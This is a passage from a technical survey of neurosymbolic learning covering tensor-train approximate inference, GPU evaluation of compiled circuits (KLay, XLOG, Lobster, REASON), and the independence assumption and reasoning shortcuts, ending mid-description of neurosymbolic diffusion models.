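APRICOT, the family of methods in *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?*, compresses factors in a similar way but then multiplies them to keep track of shared variables. It treats a constraint as a table with one dimension per variable and an entry of 1 for each satisfying assignment. The table for 9×9 Sudoku would have 9^81 entries. A tensor train represents such a table as a row of small blocks, one per variable. Each value of a variable selects a matrix from the variable's block, and multiplying the selected matrices from left to right gives the table entry.

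The running formula has an exact tensor train of rank 2:

| Variable | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| b | rows (0, 1) and (0, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) |
| c | column (1, 1) | column (1, 0) |

If a is true and b is false, the first two matrices give (1, 0), and multiplying by either column for c gives 1, so the assignment satisfies the formula. If a and b are both false, the first two matrices give (0, 0), so the product is 0 and the formula is not satisfied.

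To compute the weighted model count, the program replaces the choice at each variable by an average weighted by the network's outputs:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.25\end{pmatrix} = 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475$$

A tensor train is therefore another circuit of sums and products. It can use variables with many values directly, and its blocks may contain negative numbers, which sometimes makes it much smaller than a logical circuit.

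Two tensor trains are simple to multiply exactly if both list the variables in the same order. The program combines their blocks variable by variable, and the ranks multiply. The rule that two Sudoku cells differ has rank 9, so three such rules spanning the same point in the order can produce a rank of 9³ = 729. Storage grows with the square of the rank, and a full Sudoku has 810 of these rules.

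APRICOT therefore recompresses the products. One method, TT-ROUND, takes each connection in the train in turn, splits the information passing through that connection into components ordered by size, and discards the smallest. It does this during the multiplication, without first building the large product. Other methods reconstruct the product from some of its entries. The entries of the compressed table are no longer exactly 0 or 1.

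If ε is the square root of the summed squared errors over all table entries, the error in the weighted model count satisfies

$$|\widehat{\mathrm{WMC}} - \mathrm{WMC}| \;\le\; \epsilon\,\lVert P\rVert \;\le\; \epsilon$$

where ‖P‖ is the square root of the summed squared probabilities of all assignments. When the program multiplies N approximate factors exactly, their errors add up to roughly N times the largest one. TT-ROUND also keeps track of the error it adds.

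This guarantees a small absolute error, which is not enough when the probability is tiny. For example, the 9×9 Sudoku rules have probability 3 × 10^−56 under an untrained network. Even the tighter of the two bounds keeps the relative error below 100% in this case only if ε is less than about 10^−17.

The methods combine the three steps differently:

| Method | Circuits for factors | Multiplication | Remaining factors |
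|---|---|---|---|
| Exact compilation | exact | exact, until one is left | none |
| Product fuzzy logic | exact | none | independent |
| Semantic Strengthening | exact | exact, within a budget | independent |
| CTSketch on overlapping factors | compressed | none | independent |
| APRICOT A | compressed | exact | independent |
| APRICOT B | compressed | exact and recompressed | independent |
| APRICOT C | compressed | exact and recompressed | none |

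### Counting Sudoku boards

The APRICOT researchers first used the methods to count valid Sudoku boards, because mathematicians already know the correct numbers.

| Board | Valid boards | Exact compilation |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 288 | possible with SDDs |
| 6×6 | 28,200,960 | possible with D4, but not with SDDs |
| 9×9 | 6.67 × 10^21 | not possible with any known compiler |

D4 succeeds on 6×6 because its circuits don't have to follow a vtree. Part of the difficulty comes from the encoding, because with true-or-false variables a 9×9 board needs 729 variables and 10,287 clauses instead of 81 variables and 810 rules.

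On the two larger boards, multiplying more factors before assuming independence made the counts far more accurate, and recompression allowed more multiplications. The order mattered as well. In one test on 6×6, the program reduced 216 factors to five with TT-ROUND and treated those five as independent:

| Order of multiplication | Maximum rank | Time | Estimate wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
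| Factors with the most shared variables first | 500 | 42.4 s | 20 |
| Random | 500 | 94.7 s | 2,600 |
| Factors with the most shared variables first | 50 | 5.1 s | 93 |

The best order joins closely connected factors early, as Semantic Strengthening does. It is based on the number of variables the factors share rather than on their mutual information, which can't be computed without the network's outputs.

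On 9×9 boards, some heavily compressed circuits had nearly the right total count but were poor at telling valid boards from invalid ones. Their totals were close because errors on individual boards canceled in the sum. A network trained with such a circuit could learn to prefer the wrong boards, so the researchers recommend stopping compression when the accumulated error bound exceeds a set tolerance.

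### When ignoring dependence harms learning

Inaccurate probabilities don't always prevent a network from learning. The researchers compared APRICOT with full independence on six tasks, with ten runs each. Two tasks were judging and completing images of Sudoku boards, and two were adding and multiplying numbers given as images. The other two used pictures of colored shapes, labeled in one task with whether all the objects were different and in the other with the number of distinct objects. On the four tasks without Sudoku boards, they used APRICOT C and also tested exact compilation.

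Assuming independence worked well on both Sudoku tasks and on checking whether all objects differ, where every method that could run recognized close to 99% of the digits or objects. It fell far behind on arithmetic with longer numbers and on counting distinct objects. APRICOT matched exact compilation where that was possible and continued to work on some larger problems where it was not. Exact compilation remained possible for addition, because an SDD with a suitable vtree handles long numbers efficiently.

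The likely reason is the hidden variables that the harder tasks use to connect their factors. Column-by-column addition has one factor per column:

$$A_k + B_k + C_{k-1} = Y_k + 10\,C_k$$

A and B are the digits the network reads, Y is the labeled digit of the sum, and C is the carry. The carry out of one column is the carry into the next, so both factors must use the same value. When the system evaluates the factors separately, it sums over the carry in each, so the result can combine a carry of 1 out of one column with a carry of 0 into the next.

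Suppose two two-digit numbers add up to 52, and the network has already classified the tens digits as 2 and 3. There can be no carry, so the units digits must add up to 2, which leaves three pairs. If the factors are independent, the tens digits don't constrain the units digits, so the units column also allows a sum of 12 and therefore seven more pairs.

In Sudoku, the factors share only the cells, and the network has an output for each cell. All the factors that involve a cell act on that output, so training can bring them into agreement. Training can't do this for factors that share a carry, because the network has no output for the carry. Counting distinct objects has the same problem, because its factors share running counts.

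This explanation is a hypothesis. The two tasks with colored shapes support it, since they use similar images but only the counting task has hidden variables. But the tasks also have different kinds of labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. In the DeepLog experiments, product fuzzy logic did almost as well as exact probability on four-digit addition, perhaps because the formula was divided differently.

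Some of the averages include runs that failed completely. On arithmetic, nearly half of the runs with independent factors did not converge. When counting distinct objects, APRICOT failed in one of ten runs with 8 objects and three of ten with 16. Tuning might prevent some of these failures. The comparison on multiplication is also uneven. The finer division into factors gave the independent method almost no gradient, so it used a coarser division, which ran out of memory at three digits.

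The Sudoku results are good because the network only has to read the digits, and an ordinary solver then completes the board. In the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, the network had to fill in the missing entries itself, and joining dependent factors raised accuracy from 22.1% to 28.0%.

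## Running circuits on graphics processors

During training, a neurosymbolic system evaluates its circuit, exact or approximate, for every batch of examples, alongside a neural network that usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU has thousands of simple cores and works best when many of them perform the same operation on neighboring numbers. Neural networks mostly multiply large matrices, which fits this pattern, but compiled circuits fit it so badly that many neurosymbolic systems ran them on an ordinary processor (CPU).

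### Why circuits suit GPUs badly

Sparsity is one obstacle to running circuits on graphics processors. Two neighboring layers of 10,000 nodes have 100 million possible connections, but if every node has two inputs, only 20,000 of them exist. A connection matrix like those in a neural network would be 99.98% zeros. In the largest circuits that Maene and colleagues tested, fewer than one in a million possible connections existed. Probabilistic circuits with learned weights are usually much denser, so their software can rely on matrix products. Those techniques don't carry over to circuits compiled from logic.

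The connections are also irregular. Biberstein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lobster*, explain that GPU threads run in groups of 32 that must all execute the same instruction, and that memory is fastest when a group reads consecutive locations. In a circuit, some nodes add while others multiply, and a node's inputs may be scattered across memory. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, measured the effect on a system with an Nvidia A6000 GPU:

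| | Matrix multiplication | Logic | Marginal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing throughput, share of maximum | 96.8% | 14.7% | 35.0% |
| Reads that found their data in the fastest cache | 88.5% | 37.0% | 42.4% |
| Main memory bandwidth in use | 39.8% | 70.3% | 60.8% |

Logic and probability calculations thus leave most of the arithmetic units idle while they wait for data from memory.

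The usual software slowed circuits further by evaluating one node at a time. Each node then needs its own GPU operation, and starting an operation takes much longer than a single multiplication. On the circuit for 12×12 Warcraft routes, this method took 18.9 seconds per training example on a GPU and 11.5 seconds on a CPU. According to Maene and colleagues, one group concluded in 2020 that arithmetic circuits were too sparse to run efficiently on GPUs, and another had judged GPUs impractical because circuits need so much memory bandwidth. JUICE, a circuit library with custom GPU code, also ran more slowly on a GPU than on a CPU.

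### KLay: sorting a circuit into layers

KLay, short for "knowledge layers", reorganizes a compiled circuit so that a GPU can process many nodes at once. The first three steps prepare the graph:

1. KLay computes the height of every node. Leaves have height 0, and every other node is one higher than its highest input. Nodes of the same height can't depend on each other, so they form a layer that the GPU can compute in parallel. Products and sums alternate, so each layer needs only one kind of operation.
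2. If a node takes an input from further down than the layer directly below, KLay adds pass-through nodes, which have a single input and copy its value upward one layer at a time. Each layer then depends only on the one before it.
3. KLay merges duplicate nodes. It gives every leaf a hash, a number computed from the leaf's literal, and computes the hash of every other node from the hashes of its inputs. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, so b × c and c × b get the same hash and become one node.

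The small circuit for the running formula, (b and c) or (not b and a), already has this form, with four leaves, two products and a sum. The larger circuit, which comes from branching on a, needs pass-through nodes. It computes a × (not b + b × c) + not a × (b × c). Its first product multiplies the leaf a by a sum from the second layer, so the value of a must pass through two extra nodes. With all the pass-through nodes added, the circuit grows from five inner nodes to eleven.

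Merging offsets some of this growth. When several nodes higher up use the same leaf, they can share one chain of pass-through nodes. SDDs also tend to contain duplicate products. On random formulas, KLay's version had fewer nodes on average than the original SDD. Circuits from D4 contain no duplicates and are less balanced, so they grow more. Finding all duplicates takes time proportional to the number of connections, if different nodes never receive the same hash.

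KLay can also combine several circuits into one with several outputs, such as one for each of the 19 possible sums in MNIST addition. It merges any parts the circuits share and evaluates them all together. A batch can then contain examples with different labels, and therefore different formulas.

### Two index lists per layer

KLay then replaces the graph with two lists of numbers for each layer. For every connection, list S gives the position of the input node in the layer below, and list R gives the position of the node that receives it. Suppose the leaves of the small circuit are in the order a, b, not b, c, with positions starting at 0, and b × c comes before not b × a. The lists are:

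| Layer | Operation | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | product | 1, 3, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | sum | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The six columns of numbers correspond to the circuit's six connections. With the usual outputs, the leaf values are 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.25, and the evaluation goes as follows:

1. Indexing with the first S picks out leaves 1, 3, 2 and 0, which gives 0.1, 0.25, 0.9 and 0.5.
2. The first R assigns the first two values to product 0 and the last two to product 1. Multiplying within each group gives 0.025 and 0.45.
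3. The second S picks out both products, and the second R assigns them to the same sum, which is 0.475.

A scatter-reduce operation combines values that have the same number in R. PyTorch and JAX already include fast versions of indexing and scatter-reduce, so KLay needs no GPU code of its own. The number of these operations depends on the number of layers instead of the number of nodes. For a batch, each position holds one value per example, and the lists stay the same.

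The lists are also used in the downward pass, where R shows which node's derivative each connection receives and S shows where to add the result. Both products start with a derivative of 1. Each connection into a product then gets the value of that product's other input, which gives 0.25, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The first S assigns these to b, c, "not b" and a, the same derivatives as in the original training step.

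In log space, a sum layer takes two scatter operations. The first finds the largest value in each group, and the second subtracts that maximum from each value in the group and adds up the exponentials of the results.

### Measured times and the batch size

Maene and colleagues tested KLay on a machine with an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU and an Intel i9-13900K CPU. On 110 random formulas with 30 to 80 variables, KLay on the GPU was more than ten times as fast on large circuits as every other program they tried, including one written in C. They also used four circuits from neurosymbolic research:

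| | Sudoku, 4×4 | Grid paths, 4×4 | Class hierarchy | Warcraft, 12×12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the SDD | 2,408 | 6,610 | 9,730 | 1,110,234 |
| Nodes in KLay | 3,926 | 6,590 | 26,306 | 1,155,063 |
| Layers in KLay | 30 | 24 | 84 | 84 |

The next table gives the time in milliseconds for one upward and one downward pass:

| Method | Batch size | Sudoku | Grid paths | Class hierarchy | Warcraft |
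|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node by node, CPU | 1 | 17.4 | 46.1 | 127 | 11,485 |
| Node by node, GPU | 1 | 42.7 | 108 | 176 | 18,931 |
| KLay, CPU | 1 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.41 | 18.6 |
| KLay, GPU | 1 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.59 |
| Node by node, CPU | 128 | 21.6 | 55.5 | 122 | 12,226 |
| Node by node, GPU | 128 | 47.2 | 113 | 201 | 19,325 |
| KLay, CPU | 128 | 5.64 | 4.96 | 15.4 | 514 |
| KLay, GPU | 128 | 3.03 | 2.47 | 8.76 | 72.6 |

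The paper's main results are timings for single examples. Their caption gives a batch size of 128, but the appendix gives it as 1 and reports separate timings for 128. The Warcraft neural network's CPU times support the appendix, since they were 243 milliseconds in the main results and 17,420 milliseconds in the timings for 128.

The speedup depends heavily on batch size. On Warcraft, KLay on the GPU is about 7,200 times as fast as the node-by-node method on the CPU for a single example, but 168 times as fast for a batch of 128. The node-by-node method takes almost the same time for one example as for 128 because it spends most of that time handling nodes one after another. Networks usually train on batches, so 168 is the more realistic figure. For a training set of 10,000 maps, the time spent on the circuit in each pass through the data would fall from about 16 minutes to 6 seconds.

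The circuit would then take about as long as the Warcraft network, which needs 73.2 milliseconds per batch on the GPU. On the three smaller tasks, the circuit still takes longer than the network, which needs 1.24 milliseconds or less.

Small circuits gain little from the GPU itself. For a single Sudoku or grid example, KLay is about equally fast on a CPU and a GPU. The class hierarchy and Warcraft circuits both have 84 layers, and the GPU takes 1.03 milliseconds for the class hierarchy circuit and 1.59 milliseconds for the Warcraft circuit, even though the Warcraft circuit has 44 times as many nodes. The layers must run one after another, so a deep, narrow circuit leaves much of the GPU idle.

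For MNIST addition, Maene and colleagues put KLay inside DeepProbLog and measured the time for one pass through the training data, with a batch size of 128:

| Method | One-digit numbers | Two-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, CPU | 241.6 s | 323.3 s |
| Scallop with the three most probable proofs, CPU | 52.3 s | 601.2 s |
| KLay, CPU | 2.08 s | 2.10 s |
| KLay, GPU | 1.26 s | 1.25 s |

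Most of the speedup comes from the layers and batching, not from the GPU. KLay on the CPU is over a hundred times as fast as DeepProbLog, which processes one example at a time, and the GPU reduces the remaining time by only 40%. KLay is also faster than Scallop, even though KLay computes exact probabilities.

Circuits still grow with the number of digits, however fast they are evaluated. KLay's circuit for addition has 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers. Encoding the addition column by column avoids this growth, so changing the encoding can save more time than using a better processor.

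### DeepLog: KLay as a standard component

DeepLog, the common backend for neurosymbolic languages, uses KLay to run its circuits. Manhaeve and colleagues report the average time per MNIST addition query, including the neural network, here in microseconds:

| Digits per number | DeepProbLog, CPU | DeepLog, CPU | DeepLog, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,140 | 10.9 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 35,200 | 41.3 | 1.52 |
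| 3 | 132,000 | 2,430 | 152 |
| 4 | – | 196,000 | 54,000 |

DeepLog runs 16 to 27 times as fast on the GPU as on the CPU for up to three digits, but only 3.6 times as fast for four. Adding the fourth digit multiplies the time by about 355 on the GPU, compared with 81 on the CPU. This may be because a very large circuit leaves less memory for processing many queries at once.

### XLOG: compiling and checking on the GPU

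KLay speeds up circuits that another program has already compiled. According to PyPI's *Arithmetic circuits on the GPU*, the library loads circuits produced by PySDD or D4, which both run on the CPU. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026) describes a logic programming system that also compiles circuits on the GPU. XLOG turns a program into a CNF formula, compiles the formula into a Decision-DNNF and smooths the result, while the CPU coordinates the work. Like KLay, it then evaluates the circuit one layer at a time.

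XLOG also certifies the smoothed circuit against the CNF formula before using it. Otherwise, a compiler error could silently produce wrong probabilities and gradients. The certificate relies on resolution proofs, which derive new clauses in small, easily checked steps. For example, (a or b) and (not b or c) together imply (a or c). The GPU checks the steps of the proof. The certificate covers the translation from the CNF formula to the circuit, but not the earlier translation from the program to the formula. Determinism and the other properties needed for counting come from the way XLOG builds the circuit, not from this check.

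Keeping the data on the GPU avoids copying it back and forth. Dubrovin and colleagues estimate that a round trip for 160 megabytes takes about 5 milliseconds. But in MNIST addition, these transfers take up about 10% of a training step at a standard batch size, so removing them can't speed up training much.

XLOG reached 95.6% accuracy on MNIST addition, compared with 94.7% for Scallop, but Dubrovin and colleagues make no claim about which trains faster. For exact inference, XLOG gives the same answers as ProbLog2, the current version of ProbLog, but is slower, even though ProbLog2 runs on a CPU. XLOG is therefore more useful at present for its checked circuits than for its speed.

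### Lobster: logic programs without a compiled circuit

Lobster avoids compilation by running Scallop programs directly on the GPU. It stores facts in tables, with one column per argument and another for the tag that records each fact's probability or proof. It applies a rule as a database operation on whole columns, such as matching every known path with every connection that extends it. To process a batch of examples, Lobster adds a column with each fact's example number, so that facts from different examples never combine.

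Running on a GPU requires a cruder approximation. GPU programs should reserve memory before they start, so every tag needs a fixed maximum size. Lobster keeps only the most probable proof of each fact and limits that proof to 300 facts, whereas Scallop can keep several proofs. Facts that appear only in discarded proofs then get no gradient, as in the coin game with k = 1. Biberstein and colleagues found that one proof is enough for many programs.

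Across eight applications, Lobster was 5.3 times as fast as Scallop on average, and in some cases over 100 times as fast. Most of the tests used two 20-core Intel Xeon CPUs and an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti GPU. The gain was much smaller on Pathfinder, a task in which a network and a short program decide whether dashed lines connect two dots in an image. Training took 32 hours instead of 41, which suggests that Lobster had little effect on most of the work. In earlier experiments with Scallop, the network and program together reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for a network alone.

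### REASON: a separate chip for circuits

REASON is a design for a coprocessor that would sit beside the GPU's cores and handle logic and probability while the GPU runs the network. Its processing units form small trees that combine values from the leaves to the root. A compiler splits every node with more than two inputs into two-input nodes, then cuts the circuit into pieces that fit the trees. It also removes connections through which little probability flows. Removing them reduced memory use by 32% on average with almost no change in accuracy, but makes the probabilities approximate.

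Wan and colleagues report that REASON is 12 times as fast as the A6000 GPU and 50 times as fast as the Orin NX, a small GPU for devices such as robots. The design occupies 6 square millimeters and uses 2.12 watts. These results come from a detailed simulation and a chip layout, not a manufactured chip.

The reported 12-fold speedup is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' profile of the workloads. In Ctrl-G, which guides a language model with a hidden Markov model, the language model accounts for 36% of the running time. Even if REASON did everything else instantly, the whole task would run at most 2.8 times as fast on the same GPU. The 12-fold figure is supposed to cover complete tasks, but it more likely reflects the logic and probability calculations alone. For these calculations, REASON was compared with custom GPU code, so the result doesn't show how it compares with KLay.

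Maene and colleagues object to special hardware in general because users would have to buy it and because moving data between the network and a separate device can cancel the gain. REASON reduces the second problem by sharing a cache with the GPU. KLay avoids both problems, since it runs on any hardware that PyTorch or JAX supports.

### The compilation cost that remains

Once evaluation is fast, compilation and memory become the main constraints. The node values of the Warcraft circuit alone take up about 590 megabytes in single precision for a batch of 128. A circuit a hundred times as large would need about 59 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of an RTX 4090.

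Compilation matters most for logic programs because they can generate a new formula for every query. XLOG therefore stores its compiled circuits for reuse, which made training on MNIST addition 2.74 times as fast.

Moving compilation to a GPU doesn't make the circuits smaller, so it can't help with formulas whose smallest circuit is exponentially large.

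## Independent outputs and wrongly learned concepts

Even when the circuit is exact and fast, two problems remain that more computing power can't solve. Most systems treat the network's outputs as independent, which limits the joint probability distributions the network can represent. A network can also satisfy the formula and predict every label correctly while learning the wrong meanings for its concepts. Some approximate compilers also treat the constraints as independent, which is a different approximation from treating the outputs as independent.

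### One light or the other

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a traffic light as their example. A network predicts whether the red light is on and whether the green light is on, and the rule is that they can't both be on. With independent outputs, the semantic loss is

$$L = -\log\big(1 - P(\text{red})\,P(\text{green})\big)$$

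The loss reaches 0 only if P(red) or P(green) is 0. Suppose glare makes it impossible to see which light is on, although one of them clearly is. The right belief gives "only red" and "only green" a probability of 0.5 each, but independent outputs can't express it:

| Belief | Only red | Only green | Neither | Both | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right belief | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent outputs, 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.288 |
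| Independent outputs, 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent outputs, 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on this loss therefore pushes the network to rule out one of the lights without any evidence about which one. Small initial differences can determine which light it rules out. If P(red) is 0.9 and P(green) is 0.8, the gradient at the logit is 0.257 for red and 0.514 for green, so P(green), which was already lower, falls faster.

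A semantic probabilistic layer avoids part of the problem because it divides by the probability of the rule. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 then give each of the three valid combinations a probability of 1/3. Semantic loss does not divide by this probability, so it rewards only distributions that the independent outputs can express by themselves.

### Where the loss is zero

The same thing happens with other formulas. An implicant is a choice of values for some of the variables that makes the formula true whatever the others are. van Krieken and colleagues prove that independent outputs satisfy a formula with certainty if and only if the outputs that equal 0 or 1 form an implicant. A variable whose output is strictly between 0 and 1 can be either true or false, and under independence every combination of these values has positive probability, so every combination must satisfy the formula.

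The running formula, (a or b) and (not b or c), has three smallest implicants: a with not b, b with c, and a with c. At least two of the three outputs must therefore be certain for the loss to reach 0. For the exclusive-or of two variables, which is true when exactly one of them is true, both outputs must be certain. This biases the network towards overconfidence, since the loss rewards certainty even where the data leave several possibilities open.

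The theorem also explains why training can get stuck. For the exclusive-or, the loss is 0 only at (0, 1) and (1, 0). A network that has reached one of these points can't move gradually to the other without raising its loss. In MNIST addition, the zero-loss solutions for a given sum are also isolated points. If the network could give every combination its own probability, the loss would be a convex function of those probabilities, and the network could move between solutions without raising it.

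Removing the independence assumption doesn't remove the overconfidence. Van Krieken and colleagues ran gradient descent on the traffic light rule from many starting points, once with two independent outputs and once with a softmax over the four combinations. The independent outputs always ended with one light ruled out, as the theorem predicts. The softmax solutions varied more, but most were still close to certainty because gradient descent gives the largest boost to the valid combination that is already most probable. For example, if the valid combinations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, their gradients are −0.171, −0.086 and −0.043, so the first gets the largest increase.

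### The reply: examples that break the rule

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, object that the 2024 analysis uses only half of the loss, the part for examples that obey the rule. Systems such as DeepProbLog also train on examples labeled as breaking the rule, for which the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule fails.

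They tested this in DeepProbLog with pairs of MNIST images, in which a 1 stood for a light that is on and a 0 for a light that is off. The labels showed only whether a pair obeyed the rule. They compared three set-ups:

- Two independent networks, trained on both kinds of example, learned to recognize all four combinations almost perfectly.
- One network with a softmax over the four combinations separated valid pairs from invalid ones, but it assigned every valid pair to the same combination.
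- Two independent networks, trained only on valid pairs, predicted "both off" for everything, including pairs with both lights on.

The invalid pairs let the networks learn the digits correctly. Only one combination breaks the rule, so both images in a pair labeled "invalid" must show a 1. Once the networks recognize a 1, they can learn what a 0 looks like from the valid pairs.

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires also point out that researchers often combine semantic loss with an ordinary loss on labeled data, which can correct semantic loss's bias. A DeepProbLog program can also express dependent events by adding facts, as in the example of an earthquake that depends on a burglary. Marra and colleagues agree that independence is a modeling choice and that the criticism applies only to systems that impose it. In practice, many systems impose it because researchers usually run benchmark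 programs without adding such facts.

The experiments show that independent outputs can work well on a task where the labels determine the concepts. The outcome is different when the labels do not determine them.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two digits, each 0 or 1, so it is 1 when the digits differ and 0 when they match. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every label right, so its loss is 0, the same as for a network that reads the digits correctly. This is called a reasoning shortcut, and it can occur even when the formula is correct, the labels contain no errors, and the training data include every combination of digits.

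van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a network with independent outputs on this task 20 times. All 20 runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them learned the swapped digits.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious case. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still makes the right decision every time. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. The system's explanations are also wrong, since it attributes a stop for a pedestrian to a red light. The shortcut does no harm if the system only has to predict the same labels on similar data.

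Weaker supervision allows even simpler shortcuts. In an example from Marra and colleagues, a network must read three images of digits so that the first two add up to the third, without being given any number. Reading every image as 0 satisfies the rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

### When the labels determine the concepts

Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts in a task by considering every way to map the true concepts to learned ones. They count the mappings that preserve the label for every combination of concepts in the training data, then subtract one for the mapping in which every concept is correct.

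If M combinations of concepts lead to the same label, each can be mapped to any of the M without changing the label, which gives M^M possible mappings for that label. For the exclusive-or, two combinations lead to each label, so there are 2² × 2² − 1 = 15 shortcuts after subtracting the correct mapping. In a version of the driving task with three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian), only one of the eight combinations allows the car to go. The other seven all mean "stop", which gives 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.

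These counts are for a single network that takes the whole input and can learn any replacement. Applying the same network to each image separately rules out most of these replacements. In the exclusive-or task, only the swap remains, because the network must label a 0 the same way wherever it appears.

In MNIST addition, reading each image separately removes every shortcut. A pair of images of the digit d has the label 2d, so the network can only read d as d. Marconato and colleagues give the general condition, from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, that inputs repeating a single concept must have a different label for each concept. Addition meets this condition, but exclusive-or doesn't, since 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 both have the label 0.

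The training data must also contain enough variety. If the only pairs were 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, a network could classify them as 3 with 6 and 1 with 4 and still get both sums right. The concept error can also be larger than the label error. The guarantee for k images only bounds the concept error by something on the order of the k-th root of the label error, so for two images, a label error of 1% allows a concept error on the order of 10%.

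If a task has no shortcuts of this kind, any probability-based system that fits the labels perfectly has learned the right concepts. The main types of system share the same shortcuts, whether they use a circuit, fuzzy logic or a search for consistent labels, so changing the reasoning method doesn't remove them. Before training, researchers can count the shortcuts with a model counter, the same kind of tool that evaluates the formulas. According to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), the benchmark suite rsbench includes procedures for checking whether a task has shortcuts.

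Marconato and colleagues also mention a simpler test from 2026, which checks whether swapping two concept values turns one valid reading into another. If it does, the task has shortcuts, but a task can have shortcuts even if no such swap exists. For example, in the successor task from the ontology experiments, which has a cycle of five digits, swapping any two digits breaks the rule, but shifting them all doesn't.

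### Removing shortcuts

Labels for some of the concepts are the most reliable remedy, according to van Krieken and colleagues, but people have to provide them. Training on a second task can also help if it separates concepts that the first one confuses. The same counting method shows how many shortcuts each remedy leaves in the exclusive-or task:

| Training information | One network sees both images | Same network reads each image |
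|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or labels | 15 | 1 |
| Also digit labels for pairs of two zeros | 7 | 0 |
| Also the sum of the digits | 3 | 0 |
| Also digit labels for all four kinds of pair | 0 | 0 |

The sum still leaves three shortcuts in the first column because a network that sees both images can confuse the pair (0, 1) with (1, 0), which has the same sum. In the driving task, the ambulance rule would be a useful second training task because red lights and pedestrians lead to different decisions under that rule.

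Labels for properties of the concepts can be enough to prevent the model from learning the wrong concepts. In the successor task, some facts about whether digits were even or prime ruled out the shifted readings.

Other remedies change how the network learns. Abductive learning takes the combinations of concepts that fit the label and trains the network on the one closest to its current prediction. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* cites a proof that this lowers the risk of shortcuts if the measure of closeness is suitable. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* encodes rules and constraints in a single matrix, and its experiments suggest that how a system connects the logic to the network strongly affects which concepts the network learns.

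### Expressing doubt about the concepts

If the data cannot distinguish the correct reading from a shortcut, a network should at least give some probability to both. For a 0 and a 1 in the exclusive-or task, it should give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. Users would then know which concepts not to trust, and could ask people to label those first.

Independent outputs usually can't spread probability over only the readings of an input that fit its label. In the two-concept example, outputs of 0.5 give all four pairs a probability of 0.25, which reduces label accuracy to chance. In their 2025 paper on shortcuts, van Krieken and colleagues prove that independent outputs can spread probability over several readings only if those readings are exactly the ways to complete an implicant. This happens when the label fixes some concepts completely and doesn't depend on the others, which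 is true of few practical tasks.

One solution is to train several networks and average their predictions. BEARS (2024) does this and encourages the networks to learn different concepts. If one network reads the digits correctly and another swaps them, both predict the right label, and their average gives each reading a probability of 0.5. The average's outputs are dependent even though each network's are independent. In the worst case, covering every reading takes exponentially many networks.

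A single network can also predict the digits jointly. van Krieken and colleagues tested a softmax over the four digit pairs and an autoregressive network that predicts the first digit, then the second given the first. They trained each network with semantic loss and with a loss that favors equal probability for every pair consistent with the label. The table gives label accuracy, concept accuracy and calibration error, all in percent. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

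| Network and loss | Traffic light: label, concept, calibration error | Exclusive-or: label, concept, calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.9, 99.9, 0.2 | 99.8, 45.0, 55.0 |
| Softmax over pairs, semantic loss | 99.9, 69.3, 29.7 | 99.7, 53.6, 45.0 |
| Softmax over pairs, equal probability | 99.9, 75.7, 0.8 | 99.7, 45.6, 6.6 |
| Autoregressive, semantic loss | 99.9, 99.9, 0.1 | 99.9, 45.0, 55.0 |
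| Autoregressive, equal probability | 99.8, 88.8, 15.0 | 99.9, 51.0, 10.2 |

The traffic light column confirms Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires's result that independent outputs do very well on a task without shortcuts. On the exclusive-or, they give wrong concepts with high confidence in more than half of the runs. The equal-probability loss corrects the confidence but provides no information about which reading is right, so concept accuracy stays near 50%.

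No combination is best on both tasks. The equal-probability loss lowers the autoregressive network's concept accuracy on the traffic light because it pushes the network toward uncertainty even where the labels determine the concepts. The choice of loss therefore depends on whether the task has shortcuts.

### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, drop the independence assumption for the prediction as a whole but keep it within each step. The network starts with every concept hidden and reveals them gradually. For a 0 and a 1 in the exclusive-or task, a prediction can go as follows:

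1. With both digits hidden, the network gives each digit a probability of 0.5 of being 0.
2. The program draws a value for the first digit, say 0, and reveals it.
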